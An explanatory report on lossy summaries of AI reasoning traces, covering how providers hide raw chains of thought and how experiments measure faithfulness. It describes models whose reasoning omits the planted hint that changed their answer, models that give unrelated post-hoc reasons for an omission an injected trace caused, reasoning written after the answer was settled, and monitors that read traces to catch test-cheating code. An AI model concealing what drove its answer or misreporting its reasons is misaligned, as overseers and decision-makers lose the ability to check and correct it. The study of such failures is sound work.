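# Lossy Summaries of AI Reasoning Shown to Overseers and Decision-Makers

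## How an AI model's reasoning becomes the summary a person reads

Many AI models work through a question in writing before they answer it, and many products then show the user a short summary of that work beside the answer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives an example in its guide for software developers. The question is what the capital of France is, and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris." A summary of about seventy-five words, titled "Answering a simple question", appears between them. According to the summary, the fact is well known, and a hint of the charm of Paris's history, art and culture might be nice, but a clear and direct answer comes first.

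The paragraph is in the first person, but it is a condensed version of the text the model wrote while working on the question. OpenAI does not release the original, so nobody outside the company can check whether it mentioned charm. This doesn't matter for a question about the capital of France, but someone choosing between two bids may use the paragraph to judge the answer. Then it matters whether the paragraph still contains the reasoning that settled the answer, and whether it makes the reader more confident than the answer deserves.

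### From computation to judgment

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token comes from a very large calculation inside the model, which nobody reads directly. Developers train some models to write out their working before they answer. The full text a model writes while working towards an answer is its *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought.

A trace is ordinary text that the model writes before its answer. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) uses the example of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model writes a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, then its working, then a marker that opens a "final" channel, then the answer. A simple program reads the markers and sends the working and the answer to different places. OpenAI estimates that a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

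People usually see a *reasoning summary*, a shorter account of the trace that the product shows in its place. The model or procedure that writes the summary, usually a second model, is the *summarizer*. Anthropic explains in *Thinking*, its current documentation for the Claude models, that the summarizer is a different model from the one the customer chose, and that the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary, so it cannot correct it. The summarizer also has its own prompt. AWS warns in *Extended thinking*, its documentation for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, that this prompt may change, so summaries written months apart may differ because of the prompt rather than the reasoning.

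Information can be lost at three points between a model's reasoning and the summary a person reads. Suppose a purchasing manager gives a model two suppliers' bids, asks which to take, and mentions in passing that the firm has worked happily with one of them, Northfield, before. The model recommends Northfield, but it would have recommended the other bid without that remark.

At the link from computation to trace, the remark may bias the model's computation but not appear in the trace, which covers only price, delivery and warranty. At the link from trace to summary, the model may write in the trace that the user clearly likes Northfield and will be happy with it, and the summarizer may drop that line as a detail. At the link from summary to judgment, the summary may include the line, but the manager may skim past it or take a tidy paragraph as a sign of careful work.

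The manager reads the same paragraph about price, delivery and warranty whether the remark never reached the trace or the summarizer dropped it. But the two failures need different fixes. Even a perfect summarizer can't restore a remark that is missing from the trace, and a complete trace doesn't help a manager who sees only a bad summary of it. We can infer little about the other two links from evidence about one.

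### Terms for accounts and for their readers

The manager's remark is a *driving factor*, something in the input or the reasoning that would have changed the answer if it had been different. Someone can test this by deleting the remark, asking the question again several times (since a model's answers vary from run to run), and checking whether the recommendation changes.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an account includes the driving factors and no false ones. An account can fail by leaving out the remark, or by giving the warranty as a reason when no change in the warranty would have altered the recommendation. *Plausibility* is how convincing an account seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. The paragraph on price, delivery and warranty is plausible but unfaithful, because everything it says about the bids may be true, yet it omits what decided the recommendation. The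 manager can judge its plausibility just by reading it, but judging its faithfulness requires the kind of experiment just described, or at least a look at the trace.

A *post-hoc explanation* is a justification that a model writes after it has answered, without drawing on the reasoning trace. If the manager opens a new conversation the next day and asks why Northfield's bid was better, the model will give reasons that may read exactly like the summary, even though only the summary was based on the trace.

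The remaining terms concern the person. *Trust* is a person's belief that the system's answers are dependable, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Reliance* is what the person does with an answer, which researchers measure by whether the person accepts it. A manager who rates the system poorly may still accept its recommendation to sign with Northfield in order to finish before the weekend. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong answer, here signing with Northfield when the other bid was better. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence oneself. A manager who never opens the bids shows automation bias even when the recommendation is right.

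In a *planted-hint test*, a researcher deliberately adds a cue to the prompt, checks that it changed the model's answer, and sees whether the model's account of its reasoning mentions the cue.

An unfaithful account can still be useful. In a sample from Anthropic, the question is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the displayed thinking consists of three divisions with their remainders and the result, 21. Anyone can redo the divisions and confirm that 21 is right, whether or not the model reached it that way. The bids are different because weighing price against warranty is a judgment. No line of the summary proves the conclusion, and the manager most needs to know which factor decided it.

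### What the three providers display

OpenAI was the first large provider to hide the reasoning trace. When it released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, users saw only a summary, and developers who built products on the model got no summary, although they paid for every token of reasoning (*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek then showed the whole trace of its R1 model. Users liked it, and Western companies came under pressure to do the same.

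For a while, some companies showed users their models' reasoning. Anthropic launched its reasoning mode with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (*Claude’s extended thinking*, 2025), and that model returned its full thinking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also had public traces. The companies then restricted access again, and Anthropic did so in stages that outsiders found hard to follow.

Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' testing and safety, that it summarized only the longer thought processes. "Only around 5%" were long enough, and users saw the rest in full. Participants in a 2026 online discussion, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, tried to establish whether this was still true. They noted that the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar wording but the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did not. They could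 not tell from the text on the screen either. The person who began the discussion had the impression of reading complete and perfectly legible traces, and another participant doubted that a summarizer was being used, because the text appeared in real time.

Anthropic's current documentation settles the question. The thinking shown to customers is "never the raw chain of thought", and no display setting returns it. The summaries stream to the screen as the model works, so the real-time argument fails. The figure of 5% is out of date. An older version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* from October 2025, already described the output of Claude 4 models as a summary and told customers who needed the full text to contact the sales team. Researchers who collected Claude's displayed thinking were therefore studying the trace itself with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but those who collect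 it today are studying a summary. For the models in between, the system cards and the documentation are hard to reconcile.

On the newer Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, even the summary is off by default, and a developer who does not ask for it gets an empty field. Anthropic says this is for speed, because the answer starts to appear sooner when the server skips the thinking text. A user who instead asks the model to write out its reasoning in the answer may get a refusal. The developer does receive the full trace, but it is encrypted, so they cannot read it. Their program sends it back unchanged with the next message so that the model can continue from where it left off.

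OpenAI's present rules are much the same. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning, returns a summary only to developers who opt in, and may require their organisation to complete verification first. In a thread on the company's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, users of the older o3 models complained that they had requested summaries but not received them. An apparent OpenAI staff member replied that this was "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the request gave the model tools to use.

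Google likewise offers summaries of Gemini's "raw thoughts" to developers who switch them on. *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese page of the same documentation, adds that a summary can be empty, for instance when the model did little reasoning. Google is the most explicit of the three companies about what summaries are for. It advises developers who get an unexpected answer to study them to see how Gemini "broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion". This advice is sound only if the summary reflects the trace, which must in turn reflect the model's computation.

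These rules govern what reaches developers, who then choose what to show their own users. Providers have no such control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Users who run GPT-OSS or DeepSeek-R1 themselves can read the full trace, which lets researchers compare a summary directly with its source. However, access to the trace doesn't make it any clearer how accurately the trace reflects the model's computation.

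### Why the providers withhold the trace

The reason the companies now emphasize most is the risk of copying. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) as training a second model on a first model's outputs so that it learns to replicate the first model's abilities. The Forum regards this as ordinary when the first model's owner consents, but the companies object to rivals doing it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic argues that the harm goes beyond lost business, because developers have released such copies without safeguards to match their abilities.

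Student models learn more from full reasoning traces than from summaries, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured the difference. Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summarized reasoning. As 许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, compared with 71.8% for the student trained on summaries.

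OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, argues for protecting "exact reasoning traces" for the sake of cybersecurity. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the experiment behind it in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI trained two copies of the same model, one on the summaries that users can see and the other on the full traces of an Astra-class model, OpenAI's top tier, at work on programming and defensive security. After a further round of light training, OpenAI gave both copies two security tests. With the largest allowance of reasoning, about 520,000 tokens, the copy trained on full traces led by 36.0% to 26.2% on ExploitBench and by 38.4% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro. With about 16,000 tokens, the copy trained on summaries led by 18.0% to 13.6% on ExploitBench.

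So full traces are not better for every purpose, and a student model still learns a good deal from summaries. The results do suggest that summarizing removes something of substance. They don't show whether the missing material includes the factors that drove the answer, because a student model may also learn from false starts and routine checking that had no bearing on it.

The defences have become effective. According to 日本時事新聞, attempts in OpenAI's internal tests to extract the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimates that the data copiers harvest has dropped by around 90 to 99%. These protections are as effective against outside researchers who want to compare a summary with its trace as they are against competitors.

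A second concern is that a trace can reveal information the model withheld from its final answer, as OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) points out. For example, a customer-service model might copy a client's address or a confidential instruction into its reasoning and then rightly leave it out of the reply.

In 2024, OpenAI gave a subtler argument for showing the public a summary instead of the trace. It wanted to monitor the model by reading the trace, so it needed one that nobody had trained to look presentable. As *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* reconstructs the reasoning, showing the trace to the public would create pressure to clean it up, which could teach the model to leave objectionable reasoning out of the text. If left alone, however, the trace could contain unsafe material. Giving the public a summary in effect protects the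 link from computation to trace but weakens the link from the trace to what the public reads. The benefit goes to people who can read the original, including some overseers inside the companies.

Readability is another reason to show people summaries instead of raw traces. Ronacher, who regrets the hiding of traces, concedes that they can be long and confusing and that this is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see. Participants in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* recalled that o3's traces contained phrases such as "disclaim illusion watchers". A decision-maker may well learn more from a competent summary than from pages of such text.

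Customers mostly complain about the bill. All three companies charge for the whole reasoning trace, however much of it they show. Google says it bases the price on the full thoughts "despite only the summary being output". Anthropic tells developers that the number of tokens billed will not match the number they can see. An OpenAI request can use its whole token allowance on reasoning, in which case the customer pays but receives no visible answer. Unless a summary comes with the answer, the customer learns only how many reasoning tokens were used.

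In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) is less concerned about cost than about oversight. Companies now let AI agents carry out long tasks unattended. O'Shei argues that the trace often gives the first sign that an agent is going astray, and that a bad process runs longer unnoticed when nobody can read the trace. The argument is made from a practitioner's standpoint, without figures. A discount would not solve this problem, but a good summary might if it included the warning sign. Anthropic assures its customers that summarization "preserves the key ideas" of Claude's thinking, but a customer would need the trace to check that.

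## What a shorter account can and cannot preserve

A benefits office uses a model to assess claims for housing support. The model refuses one claim, and the accompanying summary gives two missing payslips as the reason. The payslips are missing, but when the office tests the model on copies of the claim that differ only in the address, it approves the copies from richer districts, still without the payslips. The postcode was therefore the main reason for the refusal. A caseworker who relies on the summary will ask the claimant for two payslips that would not change the decision.

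The case is fictional, but some limits hold for every summary, and a few assumed numbers show how tight they are.

### The limit set by the trace

In information theory, the *mutual information* between two things is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a text reads the same whether or not the postcode mattered, its mutual information with that fact is zero.

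Let F stand for whether the postcode drove the refusal, T for the trace and S for the summary. If the summarizer sees only the trace, then

I(F;S) ≤ I(F;T).

On average, the summary can't reveal more about the factor F than the trace does. This follows from the data processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) state in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* as the rule that computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. Whatever the summary reveals about the case came through the trace, so someone who already has the trace learns nothing more about F from the summary. The two texts together therefore give exactly as much information about F as the trace alone, and the summary alone can't give more than the two together. The difference between the information in the trace and in the summary, I(F;T|S), is what a person who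 has read the summary could still learn about F, on average, by opening the trace.

A more capable summarizer is still subject to this limit. But the inequality allows the two sides to be equal, and a single sentence could preserve everything the trace reveals about the postcode. The loss depends on what the summarizer includes, not on brevity alone.

### What silence is worth

Suppose the office has 1,000 refusals on file and the postcode drove 200 of them. In those 200, the trace mentions the postcode as a reason 40% of the time, which makes 80 traces. The summarizer keeps 60% of these mentions, which leaves 48 summaries, so the reader sees the true factor 24% of the time. Suppose also that either text wrongly blames the postcode in 2% of the other 800 cases, or 16 times. (Researchers have measured real counterparts of these rates, and they vary a great deal.)

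Before reading anything, the caseworker should put the chance that the postcode decided a given refusal at 20%. If the summary doesn't mention the postcode, the chance falls to about 16%, because 152 of the 936 summaries that don't mention it come from cases the postcode decided. If the trace doesn't mention it, the chance falls to about 13%, or 120 out of 904.

| Text | Mentions the postcode when it decided the case | Chance the postcode decided, after a mention | Chance the postcode decided, after silence | Information about the factor |
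| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace | 40% | 83% | 13% | 0.15 bits |
| Summary | 24% | 75% | 16% | 0.07 bits |

Complete knowledge of the factor would provide 0.72 bits of information here. The trace provides only a fifth of that, and the summary provides about half as much as the trace. In both texts, a mention of the factor is strong evidence, but the lack of a mention is weak evidence, so a caseworker who treats a summary that doesn't mention the factor as ruling it out is making a large mistake.

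Improving the summarizer would help less than improving the trace. With a perfect summarizer, there would still be a 13% chance that the postcode decided the outcome when the summary didn't mention it, the same as for the trace itself. If the trace always mentioned the postcode when it mattered, the same imperfect summarizer would lower that chance to about 9%. To lower it to 1%, the summary would have to mention the postcode in about 96% of the cases where it decided the outcome.

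These figures apply to a summarizer that drops mentions at random. A summarizer told to leave out personal details might drop nearly every postcode, and then the lack of a postcode in the summary would be almost no evidence that the reasoning didn't mention one.

### When the summarizer also sees the prompt and the answer

If a summarizer receives the claim form and the decision as well as the trace, its summary may reveal more about the factor than the trace does. The limit rises to I(F;S) ≤ I(F;T,P,A), where P is the prompt and A is the answer. For instance, the form contains the postcode, and refusals based on that factor may be more common in some districts than in others. But a caseworker who has the form and the decision already has this information. For that caseworker, the summary cannot add more information about the factor than the trace would, because I(F;S|P,A) ≤ I(F;T|P,A).

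The summarizer can now write a convincing explanation without using the trace at all. The form shows that two payslips are missing, the office's rules require payslips, and the decision was a refusal. Missing payslips are therefore the obvious reason to give, although they played no part in the decision. Such a text is a post-hoc explanation where the reader expects a summary.

A close fit with the answer therefore proves little about how the model reached it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that read a trace to detect some property of the output, such as code written to cheat its tests. It proves that reading the trace, rather than only the prompt, can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2·I(Y;Z|X)), where Y is the property, Z the trace and X the prompt. Any gain therefore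 requires the trace to carry information about the output beyond what the prompt contains. But a post-hoc explanation can meet this requirement, and so can a text that merely quotes from the answer. The payslip summary also meets it, because anyone who reads it can tell that the model refused the claim.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) break faithfulness into three properties of a reasoning trace. They argue that in a faithful trace, the relevant information in the prompt reaches the answer only through the trace.

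- *Sufficiency* means that the trace determines the answer. Formally, H(A|T) is low, where H(A|T) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace.
- *Completeness* means that the trace has absorbed everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. Formally, I(P;A|T) is close to zero, so someone who has read the trace could not predict the answer better by also reading the prompt.
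- *Necessity* means that the model uses the trace, so that changing the trace changes the answer. Nobody can establish this by reading. It takes an experiment.

The properties are logically independent. A trace can contain enough to determine the answer even if the model doesn't use it, and a model can depend on its trace while a shortcut from the prompt also affects the answer. Jia and colleagues call their measures diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests. They had the most trouble with necessity, where one of their measures ranked two models in the opposite order to an external check.

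All three can be carried over to summaries, with some care. Sufficiency is easy to achieve, because a text that states the conclusion is sufficient whatever reasons it gives. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), models answered questions with the help of all or part of a reasoning trace. With only the final line, they scored within 2.0 percentage points of their results with the whole trace, while removing that line lowered their scores by 2.9 to 8.5 points.

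Completeness has the same weakness when the summary contains the verdict. Once a reader knows from the summary that the model refused the claim, the form can't help them predict the decision any better, and I(P;A|S) is zero. A fair test would delete the verdict and leave only the reasons. A reader who knows only that two payslips are missing will predict the decision better after seeing the postcode, so the payslip summary is incomplete.

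Necessity does not apply directly to the summary, because the reasoning model never sees it and editing it cannot change the answer. The office can instead test each reason in the summary. For example, it can add the two payslips to the claim and run it again. If the claim is still refused, the reason in the summary is false.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to strict standards of this kind. It argues that an explanation in words compresses the underlying reasoning and can't reasonably be expected to capture every influence. On this view, an account that leaves out a factor may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, and it has enough detail if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. This is fair for a decision with twenty small influences, since any readable summary must omit most of them. It doesn't justify the payslip summary,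 though. A caseworker who relied on that summary would correctly reproduce the refusal but wrongly predict that supplying the payslips would reverse it. Whether an omission is harmless depends on whether it misleads the reader about what would change the answer.

### The case for the shorter account

So far the reader has been someone who extracts everything a text contains, but real readers run out of time. At 250 words a minute, a caseworker with two minutes can read 500 words of a 20,000-word trace. If the trace mentions the postcode in a single sentence and the caseworker reads a stretch of it at random, the chance of reading that sentence is 2.5%. Since the trace mentions the postcode in only 40% of the cases where it mattered, the caseworker sees the true factor 1% of the time, compared with 24% with the summary.

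The theory of Xu and colleagues allows for this. They fix a set V of methods a reader can use, and measure how much better the best of those methods can predict something with the text than without it. In their example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code gets almost no usable information from it until it is decrypted. The inequality still holds because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing does not create new information and can only make existing information easier to use. A good summary likewise makes information easier to use for the caseworker who has only two minutes.

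In economic theory, giving readers more text can lead them to worse decisions. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a well-meaning sender and a reader for whom processing information takes effort. Full disclosure is guaranteed to be best only when there is a single issue. With several issues, the sender can improve the reader's decision by withholding some information, because the reader then pays attention to what matters more.

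This is the best argument for summaries, but it also means that the account that produces the best decisions may be slightly inaccurate by design. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), by the same economists, describes a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which each answer is true, false or uncertain. When paying attention takes a little effort, the teacher does best by presenting some of the true or false items as uncertain. When it takes more effort, the teacher should make some uncertain items look true or false. An overseer auditing the model needs a different kind of account from a caseworker clearing a backlog.

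The argument also assumes that the sender and the reader want the same thing. Lipnowski and colleagues point out that when their interests diverge, the sender has reason to withhold information both to bias the decision and to steer the reader's attention. Providers mostly want their users to decide well, but they also want to prevent copying and to look competent.

Even a well-intentioned summarizer must know which parts of the trace mattered. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* compared traces with sentences extracted from the source documents, keeping the extracts no longer than the traces. The extracts did about as well as the traces on one set of questions and 2.2 to 2.7 points better on another, but the researchers had used the answer key to choose the sentences. A summarizer has only the text, and Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*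 that the text is a poor guide to which parts mattered.

Researchers cut the reasoning of small open models on maths problems into steps, reran the model 50 times from each point, and measured how much each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. Fewer than one step in fifty made a clear difference. In one trace, two nearly identical sentences each began a check for errors, but one changed nothing and the other raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. The best off-the-shelf model at picking out the important steps scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the data allowed. Models trained for the job reached roughly half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10 to 20% of it when the answer was right. Summarizing a benefit decision may be easier, since a postcode is easier to spot than a sign error, but a summarizer that selects whatever sounds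 important will often select the wrong steps.

The reader's time must also be the real constraint. A caseworker who already suspects the postcode can search the trace for it in seconds, which restores the 40% and works better than reading the summary. The summary is more useful to readers who don't know what to look for. *ReTrace* (2025), a tool for displaying the traces of DeepSeek-R1, provides both a summary and the original trace. A second model groups and summarizes the steps, and each group links back to the original wording because the designers expected the second model to make mistakes. The links only help readers who have access to the trace.

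Under these conditions, a summary can be more informative than the full reasoning, but it may not help people in practice. In an experiment by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, reported in *Explaining Too Much?*, people who read summaries solved logic problems no better than people who saw only the answer.

### What a summarizer is most likely to drop

Hedges are the part of an account most likely to be lost when it is shortened. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite scientific and medical sentences, and most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the expressed certainty as to lower it. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) asked three models to summarize clinical notes for the next clinician. The summaries kept about half of the findings and turned roughly two in five of those into definite statements. An instruction to preserve uncertainty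 helped, but the best model still kept the original level of certainty for only 63% of the findings it retained.

Summaries may lose more of the doubt in reasoning traces than in clinical notes, because traces express it informally ("hmm", "wait, maybe"). *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese video transcripts, found that compression tended to remove conversational hedges more than formal ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that in maths traces, steps that dealt with uncertainty were among the most likely to be consequential when the model answered correctly. A summarizer that omits expressions of doubt may therefore omit steps that determined the answer.

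Summaries often leave out rejected options by design. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) includes a prompt for turning a trace into a cheatsheet of at most seven steps, with the instruction "Remove failed or irrelevant attempts." This makes sense for a cheatsheet, but in the benefits office, the model may have considered asking the claimant for the payslips and decided against it, and a supervisor would want to know why. Another prompt in the same paper extracts only the failures, so a summarizer can keep this material if someone asks for it.

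A summary can easily lose the order of steps even if it keeps every sentence. Suppose the decision to refuse appears in the third line of the trace, before any mention of the payslips, and the next ten pages are spent finding grounds for it. A summary that puts the missing payslips first and the refusal last makes a search for reasons look like a deduction. The trace's own order is not fully reliable either. In 61% of responses from the smallest model that Du, Hoyle and colleagues tested, with reasoning switched on, a correct final answer was already more likely than not before the first written step, even if the text that followed read like a discovery.

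## Experiments on whether the reasoning names what drove the answer

In the benefits office example, the trace was assumed to mention the postcode in 40% of the cases that the postcode decided. A lot depended on that figure, because a summarizer that works from the trace can't report a factor the trace leaves out. Researchers have measured how often real models' traces mention a factor that drove the answer. For models trained to reason in writing, they report rates from about 5% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the factor and what they count as a mention.

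### How a planted-hint test works

Researchers can't look up the true reason for a model's answer, so in a planted-hint test they supply one. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models. A model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint and, say, correctly picks B. Young then chooses a wrong option at random, such as C, and asks the question again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor who knows the subject favours C. If the model switches to C, Young counts the hint as having changed the answer. Young excludes the case if the model stays with B or moves to D. A second model then reads the remaining reasoning traces and judges whether the first model acknowledges the professor in each one.

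Young used six hints. Besides the hint about the professor, one said that the model had chosen C in an earlier conversation, one put C inside tags that looked like an answer key, one said that the grading program expected C, and one presented C as the result of unauthorized access to the answers. The sixth only reordered the options. The 498 questions came from two standard tests: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. The five hints that add text changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that contained them.

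A switch from B to C doesn't prove that the hint caused it. Answers vary from run to run, and a model that abandons B at random will pick C about a third of the time. Young set the randomness to its minimum but ran each version only once. *CRoS* (2026) is stricter. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, points the hint at a wrong answer, and offers no answer options, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

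Another safeguard is to repeat the question many times without the hint. In an example from *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a model had to choose a diagnosis code, and the user guessed R18.8. Without the guess, that code never appeared in 20 runs at each of three settings. This leaves a little doubt, because an answer with a 14% chance of appearing in each run would be missing from all 20 runs about one time in twenty.

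How a study defines a mention matters at least as much. The judge in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) counts any reference to a professor, academic authority or Stanford as a mention. Young counted the same 10,276 cases in two ways. The first method searched each trace for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. The second asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer.

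| Hint | Times it changed the answer | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Answer-key tags | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grading program | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The two methods differ most in the professor case. A trace can mention the professor in its second line and then argue for C only from the chemistry. A phrase search passes that trace, but a stricter judge may not. The stricter count is probably a better guide to what a summary could contain, because a summarizer could reasonably treat a passing mention as a minor detail.

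### From 25% to 70%

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. According to Young, they added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, and found that the models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step explanations never mentioned the pattern. Those models wrote out steps because the prompt asked them to, so it was reasonable to hope that models trained to reason would do better.

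Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning names what drove its answer, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) presents the results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figure is based on its full trace, so a summarizer did not cause the omissions.

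Young's average, by the stricter count, is much higher, at 69.7%. The models range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explains almost none of the variation. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and its rate was 39% in the other study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the rise to blunter hints, including one that told the model outright to use the information, as well as possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Neither figure is a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1, so a benefits office couldn't simply use one in its own calculations.

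*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a far lower figure of 20.7% across 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. This rate measures something different because it counts every trial that contained a hint, whether or not the model followed it. In one trial, the question was what GDP stands for, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" and didn't mention the tag. Since the tag didn't affect the answer, omitting it was not unfaithful.

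In Mehta's main experiment, models chose the hinted option in 22% of trials and mentioned the hint in 70% of those. The 70% figure is too high, since a third of the trials told the models to look for hints. Mehta also didn't run the same questions without hints to check whether the hints changed the answers.

Mehta's prompt asked the models to think step by step in their replies, and Mehta searched those replies. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5.2's traces, so Mehta's 2.0% figure for that model describes the reasoning in its reply. In Young's data, a keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence but hide it from the user. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has no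 room to mention the hint. Either way, people who read only the answer miss a lot of information that a summary of the trace could include.

### Asking the model afterwards

A manager who doubts a summary might ask the model for its reasons. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works. Their method, Thought Injection, plants the hint in the reasoning trace instead of the prompt. They asked three open-weight models for lists on which Einstein appears more than 99% of the time, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Then they started the model's reasoning with a sentence that ruled Einstein out, and let the model continue as if it had written the sentence itself. One version of the sentence gave a mild reason, that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, and the other declared a hatred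 of humans.

Over 50 such questions, the share of lists with the expected item fell from more than 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the version. So the text in the trace can influence the answer. But an instruction to leave someone out is a strong intervention, and most steps in an ordinary trace matter much less, as Du and colleagues found with maths problems.

The researchers then asked why Einstein was missing.

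| Model | Gave the hateful reason as its own | Gave the mild reason as its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Otherwise the models commonly offered respectable but unrelated reasons, such as wanting to cover a diversity of fields. The rates are low partly because Hao and colleagues counted a reply only if it repeated the injected reason and presented it as the model's own. The paper also reports 30,000 injected runs and 30,000 follow-up questions, so the count seems to include runs in which Einstein stayed on the list and there was no omission to explain. Einstein stayed on the list in 44% of DeepSeek-R1's runs with the mild reason.

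In a case study, when the researchers put the hateful text in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 told the user it had left out Abraham Lincoln because of the user's own instruction. When they put the text in the trace, the model instead cited themes such as expansion and structural reform. The case study's system prompt had told the model that users couldn't see its thinking without permission, which may have encouraged it to leave out the real reason.

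These replies are post-hoc explanations. The trace contained the real reason in plain words, so a summarizer would at least have had access to it. Asking the model later is therefore a poor substitute for even a mediocre summary of the trace.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Du and colleagues found that small models often favoured the right answer before writing anything. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested for this in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They cut traces off at many points and tried to predict the final answer from each partial trace in three ways. First, they used a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Second, they made the model answer immediately. Third, they gave the partial text to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the text already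 indicated a final answer.

On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from early in the trace, while Gemini could not identify the answer from the text until much later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually. The paper measures the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the probe and Gemini improve, so zero means they improve at the same rate. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS-120B. Even on hard questions, then, a fair amount of GPT-OSS-120B's writing lagged behind its answer. Stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

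The paper calls the surplus text performative but doesn't claim that all of it is for show. Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe also recorded a large shift, and a model that already has the answer may still be checking it. On an easy question, whatever fixed the answer probably did so before the model wrote most of the text, which may or may not mention it.

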